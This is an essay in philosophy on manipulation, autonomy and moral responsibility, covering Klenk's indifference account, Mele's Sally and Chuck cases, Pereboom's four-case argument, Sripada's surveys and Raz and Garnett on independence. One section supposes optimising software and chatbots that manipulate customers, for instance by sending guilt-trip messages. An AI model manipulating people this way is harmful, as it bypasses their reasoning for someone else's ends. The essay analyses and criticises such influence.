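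Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, makes a similar point about fraudsters, who want their victims' money and rarely deceive for its own sake. This example is weaker, because a fraudster needs his victim to believe the lie and so intends the false belief as a means to the money. The cafeteria manager is harder for Noggle to accommodate, because the manager may see nothing wrong with taking whatever food is nearest.

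### Wanting a result and not caring how

Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do what he wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". He need not even be aware of this aim. Mike fits this description well, because he wants Janice to stay at home and doesn't much care what he does to her to achieve that.

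In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously plan this, but Manne thinks it plausible that she is behaving manipulatively. Manne also discusses Neal, a character in David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon", who tries hard not to be manipulative but can't stop.

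Manipulators may still need a motive in these cases. In *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jessica Pepp and colleagues point out that Manne requires one, though it may be unconscious. Without it, Joan's relatives might feel that she had manipulated them, but they would be wrong. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a conference paper about well-meant manipulation, similarly holds that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people need not be fully aware of what they are doing.

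Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative. Perhaps she is only generous and a little hurt. But if her presents shrink once her relatives start visiting, she was probably giving them to get attention, whatever she told herself.

A three-year-old who howls until he gets a biscuit has a clear aim, but he has no idea which emotions are appropriate for his parents, so he can't be trying to give them inappropriate ones. In some adults, too, manipulation is more a habit than a plan. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes it as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with other people. We may blame children and such patients less, but it would be odd if a theory implied that they couldn't manipulate anyone.

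Baron's view handles these cases better than Noggle's, but perhaps not perfectly. Pepp and colleagues note that Baron requires a manipulator to have *insufficient* concern for the other person as an agent, and that concern can be insufficient only in someone who ought to have more of it. It isn't clear that a three-year-old ought to have more.

### Klenk's indifference account

Klenk agrees with Baron that manipulators lack a kind of concern, but he is more specific about what they lack. On his account, influence is manipulative when it meets two conditions. It must be aimed at some effect, such as getting the target to do, believe or feel something, and the influencer must have chosen the method for some reason other than its revealing reasons to the target.

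A method reveals reasons if it helps someone see what reasons she has and respond to them. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this as well as arguments can. The account also covers people who manipulate with good arguments, as James did with Jacques. Klenk imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but has noticed that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. She chose the arguments because they win votes, and would have used slogans if those had worked better.

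In an earlier paper, *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk called this influence careless, and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he called it negligent. The latter paper compares it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Klenk later gave up "careless" because it suggested laziness. Iago takes great care to make his scheme against Othello work, and is indifferent only to whether Othello sees what he really has reason to believe and do.

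Joan and the three-year-old are now easier to explain. Either can be manipulative without planning to mislead anyone or falling short of a duty. According to Klenk, unintentional manipulators sulk, charm and pressure others because they are consumed by a need to get what they want.

The account should also avoid condemning people who are honest but bad at giving advice. Suppose a pharmacist wants a customer to finish his antibiotics. She picks a comparison that she thinks will make the danger of stopping early clear, but it is so badly chosen that he finishes the course in a panic, terrified of the wrong thing. She has left him with a confused belief and an excessive fear, but she isn't a manipulator. Klenk's account gets this right because she chose the comparison to show him his reasons.

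That is true at least of the 2024 version. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk instead asks whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Taken literally, the pharmacist fails this test, because she used her comparison even though it revealed no reasons. It is better to ask why she chose it, but for human influencers this brings intentions back in. The pharmacist's good intention clears her, even though Klenk doesn't require manipulators to have a bad one.

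A manipulator can care a great deal about the target. In the French film *Amélie*, which *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses, a shy young woman sets out to make people happy in secret. She convinces a widow that her husband, who had abandoned her, wanted to reconcile before he died. Amélie tells her this because it will comfort her, not because it will help her understand her marriage. Klenk's account therefore counts Amélie as a manipulator, which seems right. The word "indifferent" can mislead here, as "careless" did, because a manipulator may be indifferent only to whether the method reveals reasons. Klenk says the same of some parents of small children, who know there are good reasons for bedtime but use whatever gets the child upstairs.

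The most serious worry is that the account covers too much. The interview suit and the cologne are manipulative on this view, because people choose them for their effect, and so is a great deal of ordinary selling. The graphic picture on a cigarette packet is manipulative if officials chose it only because it reduces sales, but not if they chose it because it helps smokers appreciate a real danger. Klenk accepts that a lot of influence will count as manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't always bad. That position is consistent, but if wearing a suit to an interview counts as manipulation, calling something manipulative is no longer much of a criticism.

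### Can an algorithm manipulate?

Suppose an online shop uses software to write to customers who have left something in their baskets. The software tries thousands of wordings, keeps the ones that lead to the most purchases, then varies those. After a month, it is sending customers a message about how disappointed the staff will be if they don't come back. Nobody at the shop wrote this message or knows that customers are receiving it. If a shop assistant had chosen it deliberately, we would call it a guilt trip.

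One could object that this isn't manipulation because the software doesn't intend anything. On this view, technologies are tools and only the people who use them can manipulate, much as people say that guns don't kill people. Sven Nyholm, in another chapter of the same book, sees some sense in this. We treat manipulativeness as a vice and hold people responsible for it, and he thinks no current technology is that kind of moral agent. But nobody at the shop intended the guilt trip either, so on this view nobody manipulated the customers, even though they were treated much like Janice.

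At the other extreme, we could say that manipulation never requires a state of mind. Barnhill's definition mentions only the effect on the target, though she leaves open whether some intention is also needed. Allen Wood goes further and argues that whole institutions, such as advertising, can manipulate people. Baron replies that we should instead say that *advertisers* do. Amanda and Noel Sharkey similarly hold that a robot deceives people if it leaves them with false ideas about it, regardless of intent. Klenk observes that Othello would have the same complaint if Iago turned out to be a cyborg.

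If only the effect matters, though, almost anything can manipulate. Pepp and colleagues imagine a superstitious woman who never steps on cracks in the pavement. One day she mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack and becomes anxious. The mud has given her a false belief, a pointless desire and an unwarranted fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. A stranger in a shop who happens to look like a man's former partner, and so revives his longing to drink, hasn't manipulated him either.

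Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a feature or piece of behaviour manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in that way helps to explain why it is there. The mud's tendency to frighten people doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. But Joan gives presents partly because they make neglectful relatives feel guilty, and the shop's software keeps its message because the message increases sales. The condition excludes accidental influence without requiring the manipulator to have a mind. Klenk relies on the same distinction in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a post for Cardiff University, noting that YouTube's recommendations are not accidental, because the system has the function of keeping people watching.

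A compromise is to say that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense. We say that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle without thinking that it is trying to tell us something. Similarly, calling an algorithm manipulative may help us criticise it, ask who is responsible for the harm and decide how to regulate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Pepp and colleagues, who describe it but prefer a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent. Nyholm is closer to the compromise, saying that technologies can treat people in "manipulation-like" ways and can belong to teams of humans and machines that manipulate people. The idea of a team fits the shop quite well, since people chose the goal and the software found the means, but it fits less well if "team" implies that the people knew what the software was doing.

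Under the remaining approach, manipulation involves a lack of care. Under one version, software manipulates customers if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent this. That is a reasonable account of who is at fault, but a strange account of what happened to the customers. Suppose one company takes every sensible precaution and another takes none, and both systems send the same guilt-inducing message. Under this version, only the second company's customers were manipulated.

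Klenk's version avoids this problem because it depends on how the system selects its messages. In his example, YouTube's "watch next" system picks videos that keep people watching, regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. Similarly, a website may make subscriptions hard to cancel because this keeps customers paying, even if no designer set out to trap them.

Klenk's account and Pepp's condition can give different answers. Suppose a man with a dripping tap sees a recommendation for an excellent video on mending taps, and the system chose it only because people like him click on such videos. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, because the system would have recommended a useless video just as readily if it had attracted more clicks. If we combine Pepp's condition with Barnhill's definition, it isn't manipulation, because there is nothing wrong with his wanting to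 watch the video. The second answer seems better. Klenk has noticed a real fault in the system, but it seems more natural to say that it is *liable* to manipulate people than that it manipulates them every time it recommends something.

Chatbots raise the same problem because they can give arguments. If a company trains a chatbot to raise money for charity, and sound arguments raise the most, the chatbot is in the same position as Klenk's politician. Klenk once suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, since most of them couldn't understand what a reason is. His later account doesn't require this conclusion. If a system can have the function of keeping people watching without understanding what watching is, another could presumably have the function of showing people their reasons without understanding what a reason is. To give it that function, its builders would have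 to keep the answers that help users judge a question for themselves and discard those that only change their minds.

Pepp and colleagues give a practical argument for leaving intent out of the definition. The concept of manipulation is useful partly for finding and stopping things that repeatedly influence people badly, and legal judgements about what someone secretly intended are often mistaken. A regulator would struggle to prove that anyone at the online shop wanted customers to feel guilty. It could much more easily check the test records and see that the software kept the message about the disappointed staff because it sold more than a plain reminder.

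## If someone else shaped my desires, are they still mine?

*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and close friends, whose professor thinks she should put all her energy into her studies. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her so that she cares more about her work and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and stays to study. The professor has obviously wronged Beth, whichever definition of manipulation we use, but it is harder to say whether her desire to study is her own, now that she has thought it over and accepted it.

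People get most of their desires from their parents, their friends and the place they grew up in. If a desire were someone's own only when nobody else put it there, hardly anyone would have desires of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy points out that any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, because we hold them responsible for what they do and let them run their own lives. A good theory should therefore explain what is wrong with Beth's desire in a way that doesn't apply to everything people learn at home.

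### Endorsing a desire

In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that a desire is someone's own if she endorses it on reflection. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's desires. The most important of these are second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. Jane, the addict who feels alienated from her drug-taking, wants to be moved by her concern for her family. When she acts on her craving instead, she doesn't have the will she wants. Frankfurt thinks an addict who is glad of his craving takes the drug freely, because he has the will he wants.

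According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from interference. We may hesitate to defer to someone who gives in to a craving against her own judgement, but we are much more reluctant to overrule someone whose choice follows from her considered values, even if we would have chosen differently.

Critics asked why second-order desires should have this authority. If a craving isn't Jane's own until she endorses it, perhaps she must also endorse that endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when someone commits herself wholeheartedly, without reservations or any sense that she should keep deliberating.

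But a manipulator could produce the wholehearted commitment too. Todd returns to Jones, the man with the chip in his brain. The neuroscientists want him to rob a store and to do it freely, so they follow Frankfurt's account and give him both the desire to rob the store and the desire to be moved by that desire. Jones now has the will he wants to have, because the neuroscientists chose both parts of it.

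Frankfurt accepted much of this consequence. In a passage quoted in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011), he says that Jones isn't free if the neuroscientists keep intervening in his mind, but if they give Jones a stable character and then leave him alone, Frankfurt sees no reason to deny that Jones may act freely and be responsible for what he does.

This is less strange than it may sound. New parents and religious converts sometimes report that their values changed completely in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we don't usually tell them their new values belong to somebody else. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt using a Greg Egan story about a man whose damaged brain is repaired with a device modelled on thousands of dead people, and who has to make a life out of tastes that were originally theirs.

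### Chuck and Sally

Two cases by the philosopher Alfred Mele make Frankfurt's position harder to accept. De Marco and Cyr quote both in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of those misgivings, and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

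Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on earth. Seriously hurting anyone was never an option for her. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that made her kind and replaced them with Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds, correctly, that it fits her values perfectly. She makes a plan and kills him that afternoon.

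When they kill, Chuck and Sally have the same relevant values, and both endorse what they are doing. On Frankfurt's view, then, Sally's desire is as much her own as Chuck's is his. Most people who hear the story disagree. They blame Chuck and think Sally is a victim, and only the difference in how the two became killers could justify treating them differently.

To test whether people excuse Sally only because she used to be so nice, Mele also reverses the case. The psychologists give Chuck the old Sally's values, and he spends the next day doing charitable deeds he would never have considered before. Many people think Chuck deserves no credit for this, so their judgement of Sally doesn't seem to be mere sympathy.

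Someone could also object that nobody could survive such a change, so the woman who kills George isn't Sally. If so, nobody overwrote the killer's values, because she came into existence overnight already holding them. But she has Sally's body and memories, and we don't usually say that a person has ceased to exist just because her character has changed drastically.

### Adding a history

Gerald Dworkin's solution was to require what he called procedural independence. A person's endorsement of a desire must come about without manipulation, deception or other influences that subvert their ability to reflect. The requirement concerns how people come to endorse their desires, not how independently they live afterwards. A monk who took his vows after careful thought has procedural independence, even though his abbot now decides how he spends his day. Sally lacks it because the psychologists produced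 her endorsement along with the desire.

But this makes autonomy depend on the absence of manipulation, and many people explain manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy. If both are definitions, they are circular. This is harmless in Sally's case, because the psychologists clearly did something illegitimate. But suppose she had changed her values during a month at an isolated religious retreat, with little sleep and a lot of singing. To know whether her new values are her own, we would have to know whether the retreat manipulated her, and to know that, we would have to know whether it undermined her autonomy.

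We could avoid the circularity by defining manipulation without mentioning autonomy, as Noggle does when he says that manipulators induce mistakes. But Sally makes no mistake by her current standards. To call her mistaken, we would have to judge her by her old values or by the true ones, and Dworkin's theory was supposed to allow that a person's bad values can be their own.

In the 1991 version of John Christman's test, a desire is someone's own if she didn't resist the process by which she acquired it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and uninhibited. The test doesn't mention manipulation, but by its standard Sally's desire to kill George isn't her own, because she would have been horrified to learn what the psychologists were planning.

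People sometimes value a desire but hate how they came to have it. Imagine a violinist whose father locked her in her room every afternoon until she had practised for three hours. As a child she resisted as hard as she could. Now she thinks her father was cruel, but she loves music more than anything else, and it would be odd to tell her that this love isn't hers.

We could fix this by asking instead whether she would reject the *desire* now if she learned how it arose. The violinist already knows and doesn't reject it, so by this test her love of music is her own. But if we ask Sally the same question this morning, she has Chuck's values and may well be delighted that somebody turned her into a person who enjoys killing. The test therefore seems to get either the violinist or Sally right, depending on how we word it, but not both.

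Mele himself solves this by looking at what the process did to the person's capacities. Adults can critically assess their values, endorse or reject them, and maintain the ones they endorse. Chuck used these capacities to become a killer, whereas the psychologists bypassed Sally's by changing her values while she slept. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, call accounts like Mele's "bypassing views" because they attribute Sally's problem to this bypassing.

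This explains both cases that troubled Christman. Sally's approval of her values this morning doesn't make them her own, because that approval comes from the implanted values themselves. The violinist has had years to reconsider her love of music and has kept it up by her own efforts. Mele's view also avoids Dworkin's circularity, since we can describe how Sally acquired her values without first deciding whether anyone manipulated her. The view would apply even if a freak electromagnetic storm had changed her in the same way.

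The bypassing account has trouble with childhood, because a two-year-old can't yet critically assess anything and so has no such capacity to bypass. If bypassing requires an existing capacity, a parent who indoctrinates a child early enough doesn't bypass anything. Without that requirement, every parent bypasses a child's capacities daily, and nobody's first values are their own.

### Professor Plum and the goddess

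Some philosophers think that these repairs fail because all of them look for a flaw in manipulation that ordinary life lacks. If *determinism* is true, the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future, so factors that existed before we were born fixed everything we do. *Compatibilists* think that people could still be free and morally responsible in such a world, and *incompatibilists* deny it. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument uses manipulation to support the incompatibilists. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

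- In the first case, neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will result in his decision to kill her. He wouldn't have killed her otherwise.
- In the second, they do all their work at the start of his life, programming him to reason in ways that will eventually lead him to kill White.
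- In the third, there are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies.
- In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, who comes to have the same tendencies and makes the same decision without anyone manipulating him.

Pereboom's Plum meets all the conditions that compatibilists usually require. Plum endorses his desire to kill White, and the desire isn't irresistible. He would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough, and he often does the right thing when acting selfishly would gain him little.

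Most people judge that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.

Mele's zygote argument reaches the same conclusion with one case. A goddess called Diana wants an event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of her deterministic universe, so she can work out what sort of fertilised egg would grow into someone who brings it about. She creates that egg in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later does what Diana planned. If Ernie isn't responsible, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe, then they aren't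 responsible either.

Ernie is a harder case than Sally for anyone who relies on a desire's history to decide whether it is a person's own. Diana finished her work before he was born, so she erased no earlier values and bypassed no capacities, and he may have had a normal childhood.

### Is Ernie unfree?

The hard-line reply is that the victims in such stories are free and responsible after all. Frankfurt gave this reply about nearly all of them. Others try to explain why this reply seems so wrong. Perhaps we are so angry with the neuroscientists that we forget to blame Plum. But Mele removes the reason for anger by supposing that Diana is insane and so not to blame, and many people still think Ernie isn't responsible.

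Michael McKenna instead runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He says someone with an open mind should start with the fourth case and admit that she doesn't know whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ, she should end up equally undecided about the first case. This seems a fair reply to Pereboom, though it persuades only those who are less sure about the man with the button-pressers than about the ordinary man.

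The hard line is also easier to accept if we separate responsibility from autonomy. John Martin Fischer suggests that when people excuse the victims, they are noticing that the victims lack autonomy, but he thinks people can be responsible without it. On that view, Sally could deserve blame for killing George even though her desire to kill him isn't truly hers. McKenna suggests more modestly that people like Sally are responsible for their actions but not for the character that led to them, whereas other people can be responsible for both.

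A soft-line reply accepts that the victim isn't responsible and looks for a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that opponents who reply this way must offer a plausible condition on responsibility that Plum fails to meet in some of the cases. Mele's bypassing condition would work for the first case and for Sally. But Pereboom's supporters can usually invent a new victim who meets whatever condition is proposed, as Ernie meets this one. Todd concludes that compatibilists must take the hard line in some case, unless they say that an agent isn't responsible for any action that traces back to another agent's plan.

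There is also evidence that determinism isn't what bothers people about Sally. Suppose the psychologists transform another woman just as they transformed Sally, but in a world where chance plays a part. Until the last moment, she might kill either of two neighbours or simply faint. She kills one of them. De Marco and Cyr point out that many people would still excuse her, although nothing determined her choice. It is much harder to build a convincing case of this kind about someone like Ernie, whose designer finished before he was born.

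It seems reasonable, then, to take the soft line about Sally, because she had values of her own and the psychologists destroyed them. It seems reasonable to take the hard line about Ernie, because if his values aren't his own, it is hard to say which values would have been.

### Bill and Dr. Z

These arguments rely heavily on intuition, and Sripada tested what drives it. He asked 240 people to read about Bill, who hates Mrs. White, kills her after careful thought and wholeheartedly approves of having done so. Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had planned to take Bill from an orphanage as an infant and raise him to kill her. Half the readers learned that Dr. Z had carried out his plan, and the other half learned that another family had adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White by pure chance.

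In the version without manipulation, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed Mrs. White of his own free will, compared with only 36 per cent in the version where Dr. Z had raised him.

Sripada also asked readers whether Bill had acted on false or missing information, and whether the killing went against what he really wanted "deep down". Compatibilists can accept that either would make Bill less free. To support incompatibilism, people would have to excuse him simply because Dr. Z was the ultimate source of his desires. In a statistical analysis, readers' beliefs about Bill's information and his deeper self accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation, and the remainder wasn't statistically significant. In other words, readers who thought that Dr. Z had left Bill's mind undamaged mostly thought that Bill was free.

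In a second study, 120 people read the manipulation story with an added paragraph. In it, Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. This time 66 per cent said he acted of his own free will.

*Outsourcing the deep self*, by Björnsson, however, pointed out a flaw in the questions about Bill's deeper self. One of the statements said that the real Bill didn't truly want to kill Mrs. White and did so "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Readers might agree with this just because they saw Dr. Z as the ultimate cause, which is the incompatibilists' explanation and not Sripada's. Björnsson removed Dr. Z from the statements, recruited 361 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed two checks on their reading. With the new statements, 43 per cent of the effect was unrelated to Bill's information or his deeper self.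 The best-fitting models also suggested that people first judge how responsible Bill is and then decide what he wanted deep down.

Björnsson's wording is better, so Sripada's explanation is probably at most half right. But his results don't clearly support Pereboom either. On a seven-point scale combining free will, responsibility and deserved punishment, Bill's average rating fell from 6.6 to 5.1 when Dr. Z had raised him, which is still well above the midpoint. Readers seem to have thought that Dr. Z made Bill less responsible, but not innocent. They might have excused him more readily if the story had said outright that Dr. Z's plan couldn't fail.

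### Guilt trips and upbringings

Few of the people who influence us are much like Dr. Z. Todd observes that the neuroscientists who control Jones manipulate him in the sense that an engineer manipulates a machine's controls. We might call Irving "manipulative" when he makes Tonya feel guilty, but it would be odd to call the neuroscientists that. So we shouldn't expect to learn from their example which everyday tactics count as manipulation.

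Irving leaves Tonya's values intact, so she can use them to decide that her guilt was silly, regret giving in and tell him to stop. Sally has no values left that she could use to object, so we can't infer that Tonya loses a little of what Sally lost completely. If Tonya wishes she didn't feel the guilt she acts on, she resembles Jane, and Frankfurt can explain why her choice isn't fully her own. He can't explain this if she thinks the guilt is appropriate, even though Irving may have worked just as hard to produce it.

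Mele also has a case about small influences, which De Marco and Cyr describe in their paper on manipulators. Carl has promised himself to go six months without snacks. He feels a few moderate urges to snack every day and occasionally gives in. Then a manipulator starts flashing subliminal messages at him, which cause about one extra urge a day, and Carl gives in to roughly one in twenty of these. The messages bypass his capacities as surely as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. Yet Mele finds it implausible that Carl is responsible for the snacks he eats after ordinary urges but not for those after the artificial ones. Bypassing seems to matter much more when it replaces someone's values than when it adds an urge they can resist.

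The manipulator may still have done wrong. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation can be wrong even when it leaves its target's autonomy intact. Some everyday tactics also resemble Sally's case more closely than Carl's case does. Gaslighting, for example, weakens the capacities Tonya would need to notice what Irving is doing.

Upbringing is harder to separate from the extreme cases, because Bill's story and Plum's third case are about upbringing. Parents choose many of their children's values before the children can have any say, so having a say can't be what makes those values their own. A more promising test seems to be whether the upbringing leaves the child able to question what she was taught. Sripada's second study gives this some support, since readers were much more willing to call Bill free once they knew he had learned about morality and other ways to live. Two women may both keep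 their parents' faith. If one was free to read its critics and talk to people who had left it, while the other's parents hid all of this from her, the first has a better claim to call the faith her own.

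## Why does it matter that the control comes from another agent?

A storm that closed the airport would have kept Janice at home just as surely as her father's guilt trip did. An overactive thyroid could also have kept her there by making her too anxious to fly. Weather, illness and luck affect people's choices all the time, and nobody thinks we must escape their influence to govern our own lives. So it is puzzling that many accounts of autonomy include a separate condition, independence, that only other agents can violate.

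### Subjecting one will to another

Joseph Raz's version of this condition is one of the best known. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that for Raz, an autonomous person is part author of her own life, which requires three things. She needs mental abilities such as reasoning and planning. She also needs an adequate range of options, which a man trapped in a pit lacks because he can decide only trivial matters, and a hunted woman lacks because she can think of nothing except staying alive. Finally, she needs independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation.

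Natural causes can remove the first two conditions for autonomy. An illness can ruin someone's mind, and the woman's hunter could be a wild animal. But Raz thinks that only coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's. Suppose two people face exactly the same choice, one because somebody deliberately interfered and the other because of natural conditions. Raz says the interference always invades the first person's autonomy, while the natural conditions need not invade the second's. Manipulation can invade autonomy even if it leaves all the target's options open.

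Part of Raz's explanation is that coercion can insult people by treating them as if they weren't autonomous. This helps explain why people resent even minor interference. But the insult can't be the whole explanation, because a man who calls his neighbour an idiot insults her without gaining any control over her life.

Burra doubts that autonomy explains the difference at all. Suppose an art dealer sells a fake Vermeer. The buyer has the same false belief whether the dealer lied or was honestly mistaken, but the buyer's claim to a refund may depend on which it was. It may also depend on whether the buyer ignored a warning and who was better placed to check the painting. Burra suspects these conditions reflect rules of fair dealing, which would exist even if nobody cared about being the author of their own life.

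This may be right about refunds, but it may not cover everything that is bad about being in someone else's power. Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) distinguishes what is wrong with coercing someone from what is bad about being coerced. In one of its cases, a man's partner is so in love with him that she can't imagine a worthwhile life without him. He says he will leave unless she cuts ties with her religious community. She pleads with him, but he won't change his mind, so she does it. He has every right to end the relationship, so he may not have violated her rights. Even so, her life seems to go worse in one respect because she is living it on his terms, and rules of fair dealing don't explain why.

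### Power that nobody uses

Arthur Ripstein finds a different answer in Kant's political philosophy. On his reading, a person is free when nobody else gets to decide what purposes she and her property serve. In his example, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He does no damage and you never find out, but he has used something of yours for a purpose you didn't choose. A hailstorm could do far more harm to the house, but it wouldn't make the house serve anyone else's purposes.

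This seems to fit manipulation well, because a manipulator uses the target's own judgement to get what he wants. But Kant thought that merely telling someone a lie doesn't violate her freedom in this sense, because it is up to her whether to believe it, though he condemned lying on other grounds. A Kantian who thinks guilt trips do violate that freedom must explain why giving in to them isn't equally up to the target.

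Philip Pettit, who revived the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks that power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it. He calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. In Garnett's version in *The Autonomous Life*, the master inherited the slave, has no interest in owning anyone, feels under pressure not to free him, and mostly leaves him alone. The slave can do much as he likes, but only while his master is willing to let him, so he has a reason to keep his master in a good mood. Someone at risk from storms may also go years without being harmed, but she has no reason to try to please them.

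This idea is harder to apply to manipulation. Janice's closest friends know exactly how to make her feel guilty, and if having that power were enough for domination, she would be freer without friends. The law can't remove this power as it can remove a master's right to beat his slave, because the power comes from knowing her well.

### Being hard to push around

Garnett's own theory offers a solution. He thinks global autonomy, the autonomy of a whole life, consists entirely in being hard for others to subject to their wills. One person can subject another to his will by altering her options or her mind. If he alters her options, she isn't subject to his will as long as she could reasonably refuse to do what he wants. In either case, she isn't subject to his will if she would endorse what he was doing once she knew about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit isn't subject to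 his will, but she is if he also slips in a desire to buy his book.

Someone can be subject to another person's will even if that person doesn't intend it. Garnett imagines a husband who flies into violent rages when his desires go unsatisfied. The husband hardly thinks about his wife, but her only reasonable choice is to keep him satisfied.

The theory also implies that rational persuasion can subject someone to a foreign will. Suppose a father clearly doesn't want anyone to convince him that his missing child is probably dead, but someone uses good evidence to convince him anyway. Garnett accepts that this subjects the father to that person's will.

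On this view, autonomy depends on how well someone can resist such control. A gullible person isn't autonomous, even if she has been lucky enough never to meet a manipulator. But an autonomous person only has to be sufficiently difficult to manipulate, not impossible, so Janice can keep her friends and still be autonomous.

The theory also explains why several apparently unrelated things help make people autonomous. Legal rights protect a wife from her husband's threats, and trust in her own judgement protects her from gaslighting. Someone who has lost that trust tends to give up a belief merely because another person disagrees, even when her reasons for it were good. In the 1944 film *Gaslight*, Gregory convinces his wife Paula that she is losing her mind so that she won't discover his crimes.

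But autonomy seems to require more than independence from others. Jane, the addict who hates her craving, isn't governing herself, though nobody else is governing her. Garnett suggests that people with inner conflicts like hers may be easier for others to control. If they aren't, he would deny that such conflict reduces global autonomy. Yet if Jane were alone on an island with a supply of the drug, nobody could control her, and she still wouldn't be running her own life. Raz's account handles her case better, because it makes independence one condition among three.

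### An opponent who adapts

We also have a practical reason to worry more about agents than about nature, because agents respond to what their targets do. A sea wall of the right height will keep out most floods, and the sea doesn't adapt to get past it. But if Janice learned to ignore guilt, Mike could try sulking, or ask her brother to call.

Gideon Yaffe made a similar point about freedom, which De Marco and Cyr discuss. Yaffe imagines a boy whose captor raises him in a dark room to make him too docile ever to rebel against the king. Another boy grows up in the same conditions through misfortune and turns out just as docile. If the second boy had begun to develop differently, nothing would have stopped him. The captor would have noticed and corrected any change in the first boy, so "fewer lives are available" to him, as Yaffe puts it.

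De Marco and Cyr point out that manipulators don't have to stay around for their manipulation to work. If the psychologists who gave Sally a murderer's values had died as soon as they finished, most people would excuse her just as readily. An agent can also stand by without ever interfering. In a well-known type of case from Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain, ready to step in if he is about to make a choice the neuroscientist doesn't want, but the man makes the wanted choice on his own. Many people think he is fully responsible for it, even though the neuroscientist would have blocked any other.

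These are good objections to using adaptation to explain who is *responsible*, but weaker objections to using it to explain why people need protection. The man in Frankfurt's story may be responsible for his choice and still have excellent reasons to want the neuroscientist to have no power over his brain.

The distinction between things that adapt and things that don't only roughly matches the one between agents and nature. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and a manipulative leaflet stays the same however its readers react. Yaffe also allows that something without intentions can track and correct a person in the relevant way. By this standard, the shop software that kept varying its messages until customers bought something is more like the captor than like bad luck.

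### When an accident does the same thing

If people like Sally are excused because another agent controlled them, someone changed in the same way without an agent should not be excused. De Marco and Cyr test this with Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight in much the same way. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. Many people excuse her too, even though nobody manipulated her. Mele's bypassing view can explain both cases, because a storm can bypass someone's capacities just as a psychologist can.

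On *manipulator-focused* views, by contrast, the manipulated person is excused because another agent is involved. Defenders of these views often accept that Natalie is responsible. But unlike the bypassing view, these views can explain why many people excuse Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed before his birth, but not an identical man with an ordinary origin.

Robyn Repko Waller holds that people deserve less blame for an action if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. But on this view, a man who eats a chocolate bar because his friend suggested it also deserves less blame for eating it. Waller can say that the friend's suggestion reduces the blame only slightly, but De Marco and Cyr argue that her view gives no reason why Diana's plan should reduce it more.

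Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias trace an action to whichever earlier cause predicts it most reliably when circumstances vary. Suppose Ernie has just decided to steal something when his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets about the theft. Ernie's decision couldn't guarantee the theft, but Diana's could, because she would have foreseen the message and designed him differently. So on their account, the source of what he does is Diana's decision rather than his own.

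Marcela Herdova says instead that Ernie is Diana's tool, partly because Diana has an interest in what he does and secretly ensures that he does it.

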